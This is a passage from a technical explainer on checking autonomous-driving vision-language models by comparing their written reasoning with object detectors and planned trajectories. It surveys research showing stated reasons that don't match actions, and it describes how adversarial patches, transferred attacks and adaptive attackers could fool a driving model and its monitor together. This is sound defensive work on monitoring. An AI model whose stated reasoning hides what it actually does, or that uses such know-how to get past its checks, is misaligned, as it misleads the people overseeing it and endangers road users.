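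ORION is a research model that describes the scene, lists important objects and then gives a driving instruction. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action in at least 74% of cases in every scenario, while for Alpamayo 1.5 the figure fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian. Yet what ORION wrote had little effect on its planned trajectory. One of its own texts shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average, the same words in random order by 0.43 metres, and a single repeated word by 0.85 metres. ORION's text and trajectory probably agreed so often because both responded to the same images.

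Alpamayo 1.5's low figure has a fairly harmless explanation. The car braked early and was already moving very slowly when it got near the pedestrian, but the text still recommended slowing down. A comparison of text and trajectory needs to account for the car's current speed, or it will raise a false alarm in this situation.

The two models pose opposite problems for a check against a detector. With Alpamayo 1.5, a false "the road is clear" can itself cause a crash, so it is worth catching before the car acts on it. Attackers could also use false text to change the trajectory, which is the concern behind the attacks that Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran on Alpamayo's text input. With ORION, false text may have no effect on the driving, but correct text gives little assurance that the driving is safe.

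The effect on Alpamayo is probably weaker on real roads. Its developers trained it on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect that it relied on the text more than usual because CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar. Manalu and colleagues' results on recordings of real driving support this. When they rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's text to state a different decision, the trajectory moved by an average of 0.64 metres more than it did after a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres.

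Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the model's text had given as the reason for its manoeuvre. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging for a check that relies on the text reflecting what is in view. But the new trajectories did not always match the manoeuvres described in the new texts.

### Better driving with worse reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if writing it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, just as a driver who talks through a junction may drive better without accurately explaining why he braked.

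The researchers compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after its final training stage, which used reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers measured which trajectory was closer to the recorded drive. The later version often had the better trajectory even when its text was no different or had become worse. The size of the improvement in driving is therefore weak evidence of whether the reasons have improved.

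Foutter and colleagues found a similar gap in a planner of their own. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, judging whether the trajectory fitted the stated justification:

| Training | Average distance from the recorded path | Trajectory fits the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of annotated drives only | 6.12 m | 43.2% |
| Plus a reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 59.1% |
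| Plus rewards for accuracy and consistency | 4.32 m | 71.1% |

Rewarding accuracy cut the error by about a third, but two in five trajectories still didn't fit their justification. Adding a reward for consistency improved the fit but slightly reduced accuracy. The model that gave this reward was trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

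Another test is closer to the situation where a check would matter most. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its trajectory was in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and the text gave the right reason for the manoeuvre, in only 4.6%. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model wrote that the car would yield but planned a trajectory that steered without slowing down. A detector would have confirmed the cyclist, so the text would have passed the check.

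None of the models had trained on generated images, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads. The consistency-trained planner did better, at 7.6%. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with only 66 scenes in the test, the difference is about two scenes.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, 2026) found no statistical correlation across driving models between accuracy on causal questions about a scene and accuracy of the trajectory, so a manufacturer can't avoid the problem by choosing the model that reasons best. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes changing the training data. A rule-based planner produces the example trajectories, and the example texts come from its record of the rules and safety checks that led to each one. The texts therefore give the real reasons for the example trajectories, but the trained model could still learn to produce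 text and trajectory separately.

### When the explanation changes

A change in the text can still be a useful warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances (four levels of noise, two of fog, darkness, and glare). When a disturbance changed the text, even by one word, the trajectory deviated from the clean-image trajectory by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

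These distances are not how far off course the car would end up. The measure is

$$\lVert \hat{T}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{T}_{\text{disturbed}} \rVert_2$$

which takes the gap between the two trajectories at each waypoint, squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root. If the sum covers all 64 waypoints, the result is eight times the typical gap, since $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The 21.8 metres then correspond to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and the 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A gap of 2.7 metres is still enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

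A different trajectory is also not always worse. With clean images, the trajectories were on average 2.00 metres from the path the car actually took, and the disturbances increased this distance by only 0.01 to 0.30 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested a change in the text as an alarm for large deviations, meaning those above 5 metres by the same measure. Overall, the alarm caught 64.7% of these deviations, missing about a third because the text stayed exactly the same, and it went off in 10.2% of the other cases. The rates were 78.7% and 4.1% with the faintest noise and 63.3% and 27.1% with the strongest, so the alarm became less useful as the images got worse.

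This alarm can't work in a car as it stands, because it needs to compare what the model writes about the same moment with and without the disturbance. Each comparison used the same random seed for both versions, so that chance could not alter the text. A car on the road has only the images its cameras deliver. If a bus shelter has an adversarial patch on it, the patch is in every image of the shelter, and the car has no record of what the model would have written without it.

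Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest two substitutes but have not tested either. One is to compare the texts from successive frames and look for an abrupt change that nothing in the scene explains. The other is to train a small model to predict large deviations from the text alone. Comparing frames would have to allow for much harmless variation, since even the faintest noise, which they describe as typical of a camera sensor, changed 18.1% of the texts. It could also miss a patch that misleads the model from the moment it comes into view, because the false text would be stable.

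Comparing the driving model's statement with a detector's output has an advantage here because it needs only the current images. In one example, strong noise changed the statement from "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" to "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". Without a detector, both sentences are needed to spot the change. If a detector still finds the vehicle, its output contradicts the second sentence, and the first isn't needed. However, the same noise might also impair the detector.

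The disturbances in *Lost in Fog* all imitate natural conditions and were not designed to keep the text unchanged, but an attacker can aim for that. *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images made Alpamayo plan a new collision in 52.6% of 154 scenes while its stated reason stayed word for word the same.

### Checking the trajectory against detected objects

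If the text can stay correct while the plan leads into a collision, the plan needs a check of its own, and Feng and colleagues conclude that monitors must verify the predicted action directly. The detector's boxes can serve for this too. The check first has to estimate where each detected object is on the road and where it will be over the next few seconds. It then compares those positions with the planned ones. If the car plans to be at $p_k$ at time $t_k$, and object $j$ should then be at $q_j(t_k)$, the smallest gap is

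$$g = \min_{j,k}\left(\lVert p_k - q_j(t_k) \rVert - r_j\right)$$

where $r_j$ allows for the size of the car and the object. The check raises an alarm if $g$ falls below a safety margin.

Suppose a car plans to continue straight at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right of the centre of its path is walking left at 1 metre per second. After three seconds, the car reaches him when he is 1 metre left of the centre. With $r = 1.5$ metres, the gap is −0.5 metres, which means a collision. If he walks at 1.5 metres per second instead, he is 2.5 metres left of the centre and the gap is 1 metre. The result depends on his speed, so the detector has to track him over several frames.

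The planned trajectory is the right basis here for deciding which omitted objects matter because it shows where the car is about to go, though it is a poor basis in other contexts.

There is little evidence on how well this would work with a model like Alpamayo. Yu and colleagues' baseline raises an alarm for any road user within two seconds' reach, ignoring both the text and the planned trajectory. It flagged only 4 of the 9 unsafe plans with reliable texts and raised 33 false alarms over 91 safe plans. The lane-aware monitor with its best judge flagged 7 of those 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones.

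That comparison favours the monitor that reads the text, because people had already removed the unreliable texts, which nobody can do in a moving car. A monitor that used the planned trajectory should raise fewer false alarms than one that reacts to every road user nearby. Yu and colleagues call their version a simple reference point and note that their simulator doesn't provide some information that stronger monitors need, such as the state of traffic lights.

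Checking the trajectory doesn't make the text useless. The table shows what each comparison would do if the detector worked perfectly:

| Scene | Text | Trajectory | Text against detector | Text against trajectory | Trajectory against detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the path | "The road is clear" | Keeps going | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Pedestrian in the path | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Keeps going | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
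| Pedestrian in the path | "Stop for the pedestrian" | Stops too late | No alarm | Probably no alarm | Alarm |
| Empty road | "Stop for the stop sign" | Stops | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

In the last row, the driving model reports a stop sign that isn't there. The planned stop doesn't bring the car close to any object ahead, so the error shows up only when the text is compared with the detector's output. A misread red light is similar, because running the light causes a collision only if someone is crossing, and they may not be in view yet.

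Boxes around road users also can't reveal every dangerous trajectory. One of the unsafe plans in *Drive the Thoughts* turned left into the kerb, and most detectors have no label for kerbs. Catching that plan would take a map of the road's edges or a separate model that finds them.

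## When would the model and the detector be fooled together?

A consistency check raises no alarm when the driving model and the object detector make the same mistake. How often an attack fools the detector in scenes where it has also fooled the driving model therefore matters more than how often it fools the detector overall. An error by the driving model makes a detector error more likely if the two models share a weakness, but not if their errors are independent.

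### What shared errors cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attack fools the driving model in 60% of scenes and the detector in 50%. The share of the driving model's failures in which the detector is still right is

$$1-\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{driving model wrong})}$$

If the driving model is wrong in 60% of scenes, the detector is wrong in 50%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of scenes. The detector is then right in half of the driving model's failures. If the detector is instead wrong in 80% of the scenes where the driving model is wrong, both fail in 48% of scenes, and the detector is right in only 20% of the driving model's failures.

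| Of 100 attacked scenes | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the driving model is wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Only the detector is wrong | 20 | 2 |
| Both are wrong | 30 | 48 |
| Both are right | 20 | 38 |

The detector is wrong in 50 scenes in both columns, so testing each model separately can't show which column applies. Based on the separate rates alone, the detector could be right in anywhere from 17% to 83% of the driving model's failures. Narrowing that range requires running both models on the same attacked scenes.

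The check still raises an alarm if the driving model and the detector are both wrong but contradict each other. If they contradicted each other in a quarter of the 48 scenes where both are wrong, the check would catch 24 of the driving model's 60 failures instead of 12.

How often this happens depends partly on how the detector fails. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested six detectors and five small vision-language models that can draw boxes. For each model, they made a separate patch designed to hide the person wearing it, and pasted it digitally onto the only person in each image. They counted a failure only if the model could still find the person when a plain grey square replaced the patch. The table shows results for three of the detectors on street images from the Waymo Open Dataset.

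| Detector | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| YOLO-World | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Grounding DINO (base version) | 40.2% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 20.9% |

For a check on reasoning text, a missing box is worse than a misplaced one, although Liang and colleagues consider the misplaced box potentially more dangerous because later software can't tell that it is wrong. A missing box is consistent with "the road is clear", whereas a "person" box contradicts that sentence even if it covers only the patch on the person's chest. A box elsewhere can also help if it still lies in the car's path. Grounding DINO lost the person completely in only 1.4% of images, so it might expose the driving model's omission even in many scenes where the patch succeeds. But these patches were white-box attacks on each model in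 turn, so the results don't show whether one patch would fool two models.

### Where shared errors come from

Many vision models begin with an image encoder. Training one is expensive, so developers often start from a public one such as CLIP. Dolphins uses a version of CLIP, and so do many open-vocabulary detectors. If the driving model and the detector share an encoder, an attacker can fool both by attacking the encoder, without access to either complete system.

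Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested this with pixel noise computed only from public CLIP encoders. For each small region $p$ of the image and each layer $l$ of the encoder, let $f_l^p$ be the encoder's output for the clean image and $g_l^p$ its output for the altered one. The attack looks for noise that minimises

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\frac{f_l^{p}\cdot g_l^{p}}{\lVert f_l^{p}\rVert\,\lVert g_l^{p}\rVert}$$

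which pushes the output for every region away from its original direction. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. It fooled more than 20 models, including open-vocabulary detectors, captioning models and models that answer questions about images. Some of them used an encoder with a different architecture from the one under attack. This is the nearest evidence that one input can corrupt both a model that writes text and a model that draws boxes.

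However, the noise only pushes the encoder away from the right answer, not towards a chosen wrong one. A captioning model and a detector could therefore make different mistakes, which a consistency check would still flag. The test also used noise over the whole image rather than a patch, and its detectors were open-vocabulary. A fixed-list detector that doesn't use CLIP may be less vulnerable.

A driving model and a detector may not be fooled together even if they share an encoder. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used one public encoder, DINOv2, with separate output layers for naming an object and for tracing its outline. Noise designed to change the name left the outlines almost intact, and noise designed to spoil the outlines failed to change the name in three of the six examples shown. Only an attack on the encoder's output damaged both. An attacker who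 tunes noise only to change the driving model's words might therefore leave the detector working.

Other work confirms that attacks on internal features can affect several tasks at once. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports damage to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, among other tasks. Earlier, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) reported attacks of this kind that carried over to object detection and text detection, including commercial services from Google.

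Similar training data can also cause both models to make the same errors. If developers train both on the same collections of road images, and those contain few people in wheelchairs or lying in the road, both models may miss such people even without an attack. Hu and colleagues list similar training data as one of the factors that can help an attack transfer.

The model and the detector can also be fooled together because they share a camera. If low sun blinds it, or a pedestrian in dark clothes barely shows up at night, the detector can't recover what the camera didn't record. The detector's sharper image doesn't help when its pixels are all white or all black. An attacker could also blind the camera by shining a strong lamp at the car.

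Some objects can mislead almost any camera-based system. Suppose somebody puts a life-size picture of a person on a board at the edge of the road. The driving model writes "Stop for the pedestrian" and the detector returns a "pedestrian" box. Because the two outputs agree, the check accepts the error. The attacker needs a good photograph but no knowledge of either network.

### Attacks that transfer between driving models

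In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made one patch for each of three driving models and tried each patch on the other two models. They again used a crossing and a highway in CARLA. The table shows how often the models recommended the unsafe action at the crossing.

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
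|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Patches made for another model succeeded in 58.3% to 72.1% of frames at the crossing and 61.7% to 74.3% on the highway. Combining several models' predictions helped somewhat, but attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

Given these rates, a second driving model would probably be a poor substitute for the detector. With the LeapVAD patch, under the bounds used in the invented example, OmniDrive would avoid the unsafe action in at most 39% of the frames where LeapVAD recommends it. With the Dolphins patch, OmniDrive would avoid it in 23% to 55% of the frames where Dolphins fails.

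Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the image encoder, and report that attacks transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they class as CLIP-based. The success rates don't clearly support this. The LeapVAD patch worked better against OmniDrive, which has a different encoder, than against Dolphins. The OmniDrive patch also worked better against LeapVAD than the Dolphins patch did. Shared encoders may still matter, but a comparison of three models can't separate their effect from that of the models' other differences.

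An attacker may not even need to query a driving model. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered driving videos using only other, public models. Their success rates on two collections of driving videos were:

| Target model | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71% | 83% |
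| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.2% | 47.1% |

An attack counts as successful here if it changes the model's wording enough, measured by word overlap between the two answers. A changed answer can still be true, and the test did not measure driving. Dolphins, the only model of the three built for driving, was the hardest to affect.

### Transfer to an object detector

Neither study tested an object detector, and transfer between driving models is not evidence of transfer to a detector. The three driving models all turn an image into advice, and the attacker tuned the patches to change that advice. A detector mainly has to find a person in the pixels around him, and a poster on a bus shelter doesn't change those pixels. Bin Jahlan and colleagues used a detector, YOLOv8, to choose where to put their noise, but did not attack it.

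The most important figure here is how often a detector fails in the frames where an attack has fooled a driving model, and nobody appears to have published it. The closest measurements cover only detectors. Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, tested patches on many detectors and found that patches made with larger models transferred better. They also stress that transfer is not guaranteed, because attackers usually tune a patch to one network and one set of images.

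One of the image collections that Liang and colleagues used supports this. It shows people wearing shirts printed with patterns made against older detectors, and all six newer detectors found every person. The result is encouraging, but the test included only about 41 such images.

The patches also look different. Those made for detectors have fine, busy patterns, while those made for vision-language models have text-like shapes. This may mean the two kinds of model have different weaknesses. It also fits the results of MohajerAnsari and colleagues for attacks made against conventional vision networks. But similar evidence is missing for attacks transferred from driving models to detectors.

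Even a measured rate of joint failure per frame would not translate directly into a crash rate. In *SoK*, a review of security research on automated driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car. A car can miss a distant sign for several frames and still stop, while a short failure close to the sign may make it drive through.

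### An attacker who knows about the check

Poor transfer protects the car only against an attacker who ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker looks for an input that makes the driving model write something false and makes the detector's output match it. This is harder than fooling the driving model alone, because fewer inputs meet both conditions, but such inputs may still exist. The attacker can also choose among many errors. If it is hard to make the detector report a green light when the model writes "the light is green", it may be easier to make both of them miss a pedestrian.

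An attacker could also use two posters, one to mislead the driving model and another to hide the pedestrian from the detector. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which a patch hid objects some distance away from it. If the posters didn't affect each other and had the success rates in the invented example, both would work in 30% of scenes.

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) report that adaptive attacks fooled an object detector over 85% of the time and evaded its context check over 80% of the time in most cases. MirrorCheck's adaptive tests suggested that keeping the detector secret may help, but an attacker can build the patch against a large public detector and hope that it also fools the secret one.

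### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than interpreting the image correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, argues that the difference is small. His proof concerns a classifier that can refuse to answer when it suspects an attack. Suppose it labels a clean image $x$ correctly and, for any altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or refuses. We can then build a classifier that gives the right label for every altered image $\hat{x}$ within half that distance:

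1. Run the refusing classifier on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon$$

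and within that distance the refusing classifier never gives a wrong label. A reliable way of detecting attacks therefore yields a reliable way of classifying attacked images, at half the distance.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't show that detecting attacks is impossible. Tramèr uses the proof to test whether published claims are plausible. He examined 14 defences and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one defence was reported to have 75% accuracy against noise of size 2.9 on a standard set of small images. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% accuracy at that size. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an adaptive attack, and later attacks broke many of them.

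The proof treats the whole defence as one function, so it still applies when the defence includes a second network. Suppose a system uses a driving model and an object detector to determine whether a pedestrian is in the path, and refuses to answer when they disagree. This system is a refusing classifier. If it withstood all noise up to some size, there would also be a classifier equally robust to noise up to half that size. An engineer should be as sceptical of a claim to have built the refusing classifier as of a claim to have built the other.

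The proof assumes that the distance between images obeys the inequality used above. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not, so the proof doesn't cover posters and stickers. How much the result matters in practice also depends on whether a very slow search would make robust classification much easier. Tramèr gives evidence that it would not, but leaves the question open. The result also applies to worst-case attacks, so a check could fail against those and still catch attackers who don't know about the check.

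### A guaranteed alarm for some hidden objects

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard offers some provable protection against patches that hide objects. It runs a conventional object detector alongside a second network that estimates only whether something is present at each point in the image. If the second network finds a cluster of points that suggest an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm.

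The guarantee depends on limiting what a patch can affect. The second network gathers evidence from small areas of the image, each $r = 33$ pixels wide, at a spacing $s$ of about 8 pixels. A patch $p$ pixels wide overlaps at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

areas in each direction. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 8 in each direction, or 64 out of 2,136 areas in a driving image. The network replaces negative evidence with zero, so the worst a patch can do is erase the evidence in the areas it overlaps.

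Xiang and Mittal calculated what evidence would remain for each object in this worst case at every patch position. If enough remains to form a cluster, they call the object certified. The system will then detect at least part of it or raise an alarm, regardless of the patch's pattern or how much the attacker knows about the defence.

Few objects meet this standard. On KITTI, a collection of driving images, with YOLOv4 as the conventional detector, the certified shares were:

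| Position of the patch | Certified objects |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 30.6% |
| Close to the object | 10.9% |
| On the object | 2.1% |

These figures are minimums, because one successful patch position disqualifies an object. An attacker who could only put a patch on one bus shelter would probably fail more often than these figures indicate. Many objects in the test images are also small, and larger ones are easier to certify. At a setting where the detector found 80% of objects, the system raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images. It took 56 milliseconds per image when the two networks ran on separate graphics cards.

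DetectorGuard would add the most to a consistency check when the driving model and the detector both miss the same pedestrian. The driving model's text would agree with the detector's boxes, but DetectorGuard's second network would still raise an alarm if the pedestrian were certified.

The guarantee covers only one patch, so it would not apply to the attack with two posters. It also doesn't cover invented objects or noise over the whole image. The patch size limit in the tests was 32 pixels, about 4% of the width of a driving image. The guarantee would not have held in the CARLA crossing scene when the car was 10 metres from the crossing, because the poster took up 5% to 7% of the width.

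A successor, *ObjectSeeker* (2022), masks parts of the image in turn, so that at least some versions contain little or none of the patch, and combines the resulting boxes. It raised the certified share by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points and lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. It is also meant to find the hidden object, not just raise an alarm, so that the car can respond to the object. But it too protects only against hiding. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single defence for image classifiers covers every kind of attack.

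### Different detectors and different sensors

An engineer can reduce shared errors by choosing a detector whose encoder and training data differ from the driving model's, but that detector may recognise fewer objects. An open-vocabulary detector can look for debris or a fallen branch, but it is more likely than a fixed-list detector to share a CLIP encoder with the driving model.

A different type of model is not automatically safer. In their main test, Liang and colleagues found failure rates of 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors and 9.2% to 57.7% for vision-language models. The ranges overlap so much that an engineer would have to test the particular pair of models rather than rely on their types.

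Using a different sensor is a bigger change. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Alpamayo's road images come from cameras, so a lidar-based detector shares no images with it. A printed pattern changes the colours of a surface but not its shape, so it should have little effect on lidar. Lidar also works in the dark, and it can show that a life-size picture of a person is a flat board. If Alpamayo's text reads "the road is clear" and lidar shows a person-sized object 20 metres ahead, a poster tuned to camera images is unlikely to have caused both results.

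Lidar and radar can't read a sign or tell whether a traffic light is red, so catching a false claim about either still requires a camera. Heavy rain and fog weaken lidar. Radar has low resolution and can confuse a stationary car with a bridge or a roadside barrier.

Attackers can target lidar as well. Of the research on attacking and defending perception in automated vehicles that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 60.0% concerned cameras and 21.5% lidar. The lower figure may only reflect less research on lidar, rather than greater resistance to attack. One attack fires laser pulses at the sensor to make it detect an obstacle that isn't there, which can leave the car stuck on the road. A consistency check would flag this because the driving model's text wouldn't mention the obstacle, but the false output would come from the sensor that was supposed to resolve such mismatches.

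## How often would it raise a false alarm, and what would the car do?

If the check ran twice a second and flagged 1% of clean frames, it would raise a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Attacks are rare, so nearly all alarms would be false, and the car needs a response that does little harm when there is no attack. In the most similar simulator test, a monitor that braked hard at every alarm made the driving worse.

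An alarm counts as false here if nobody altered the scene or the image. If the driving model describes an animal that isn't there and the detector finds none, the alarm is false by this definition, even though it caught a real mistake. Other false alarms occur when the detector makes an error or when the check fails to match two correct outputs.

### Mistakes by the driving model

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often driving models wrote about things that were not there. In simulated scenes with a pedestrian, the rate was 60% to 72% for ORION and 3% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models. The Alpamayo models may do better on real roads, since the simulator's images were unfamiliar to them. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described obstacles such as speed bumps and animals.

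Hallucinations are also common with real photographs. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated captions for 300 nuScenes images and tested a way of picking the best caption for each. The chosen caption was free of hallucination 87% of the time, which they describe as a 19% improvement over unfiltered captions. This implies that about 32% of the unfiltered captions contained a hallucination if they mean percentage points, or about 27% if they mean a relative gain.

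Long and colleagues wanted to provoke hallucinations, so they used small models and shrank the images to about 400 by 300 pixels. That is not much coarser than the 576 by 320 pixels that Alpamayo receives. But their captions could run to several sentences, which gives more room for error than Alpamayo's single sentence.

The hallucination rate also depends on the type of claim. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), which tests models on images of Indian roads, reports hallucination in 50.8% to 61.6% of object descriptions, but in only 6% to 7% of descriptions of the surroundings for some models. This is unfortunate for a consistency check, because a detector can test the claims about objects, where hallucination is more common.

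A model's answer can also change when the scene does not. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions about driving scenes several times, shuffling the options each time. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in every round. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1%, and the accuracy of CogVLM, an older model, fell from 53.1% to 29.3%. A car would not shuffle the options, but its camera images vary slightly from frame to frame, and in *Lost in Fog* even the faintest noise tested changed 18.1% of Alpamayo-R1's texts. Some of these changes will contradict the detector for a frame or two and then disappear.

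### Missed objects and bad weather

Detectors miss objects that cover few pixels, are partly hidden or look unlike the training examples. In the camouflage study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, the vehicle detector was 97% accurate on clean images. If a detector had an independent 3% chance of missing each car, it would miss at least one in 46% of scenes with 20 cars. Most of those misses would not cause an alarm, because the driving model's output includes only the cars that matter to its decision, which are usually nearby.

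Darkness can affect the two kinds of model very differently. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) darkened street images from the Cityscapes collection and tested networks that assign a class to every pixel, a task similar to object detection. For one network, DeepLabV3+, the average overlap with the correct labels fell from 77% to 73% in mild darkness and to 26% in the most extreme. If the published columns follow the usual Cityscapes order, the score for people fell from 78% to 38% and the score for cyclists and other riders from 51% to 1%.

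The text from Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, barely changed as the images got darker. Of the object classes it mentioned, 12% were not in the scene for clean images and 15% for the darkest. It left out at least one safety-critical class in 72% of clean images and 70% of the darkest. All the omission rates are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests only about 50 images per condition. Still, the result points to a likely source of false alarms at night, when the language model may keep mentioning pedestrians that the other network no longer detects.

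*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. On questions about objects, counts and directions, which a consistency check also examines, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and that of Alpamayo from 50.0% to 45.1%. An obstructed lens cut Alpamayo's accuracy to 43.6%. Its accuracy changed less on questions from French driving theory tests, by little more than one point.

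A driving model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, so the check can't rely on it to decide when to ignore the text. Mammen and colleagues measured how well an uncertainty score separated Alpamayo's right answers from its wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and on questions about objects the score reached 0.517 with clean images and 0.552 in glare. Qwen3.5-9B was more overconfident in glare, where its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 63.4 percentage points, up from 49.5 with clean images.

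### When both outputs are right

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, show how much preparation it takes to compare a model's words fairly with a list of objects. They asked three models to name the objects in 1,000 nuScenes images and set strict rules:

- The answer had to be a plain list drawn from seven types of object, with a colour for traffic lights.
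- A model that found three cars had to write "car" three times.
- People on the pavement did not count, but every traffic light with a recognisable colour did.

Two people labelled the images by the same rules, because earlier work had found errors in the dataset's own labels. A synonym list then matched different words for the same object.

Alpamayo's text follows no such rules, so a check without a relevance rule may record several omissions even when both outputs are correct. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also list failures in which the model refuses to process the image, leaving nothing to match.

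Nguyen and colleagues' results show how often a strict omission rule would raise an alarm. The table shows how often Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the one important object in each simulated scene, by distance:

| Object | Over 20 m | 10–20 m | Under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 75.9% | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 99.3% | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Red traffic light | 24.2% | 50.8% | 88.5% |
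| Green traffic light | 21.9% | 41.8% | 77.5% |

Many of these omissions are reasonable. Alpamayo mentioned the stopped car less often once that car was clearly not in the way. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as filtering for relevance. The omitted red lights are less alarming than they look, because the simulated car never exceeded 8.5 metres per second. It could stop from that speed in about 10 metres, assuming half a second to react and firm braking, so a light more than 20 metres away did not yet require action.

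The pedestrian is a harder case because the text left him out 14% of the time when he was within 10 metres, even without an attack. A rule that flags an omission only when it conflicts with the stated manoeuvre would not raise an alarm if that manoeuvre was still to slow down or stop.

### Rare scenes

A detector with fixed classes learns each class from many labelled examples, so it tends to do poorly on objects with few examples and to miss objects it has no label for. A driving model with a language component has learned from a much wider range of pictures and text, so it may be able to describe a ladder on the motorway or interpret a police officer's hand signals. One reason for putting language models in cars is to handle such scenes.

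The check could therefore raise false alarms most often when the driving model correctly reports something the detector can't recognise. An engineer can avoid those alarms by marking "ladder" as untestable, but reports of ladders then go unchecked, and an attacker could try to make the model report one that isn't there.

The driving model may also be less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, as Alpamayo's imaginary animals suggest. If the text mentions an unusual obstacle that the detector doesn't find, the obstacle may be real but of a kind the detector can't recognise, or it may not exist. An open-vocabulary detector or a lidar measurement could help to tell which.

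### The arithmetic of rare attacks

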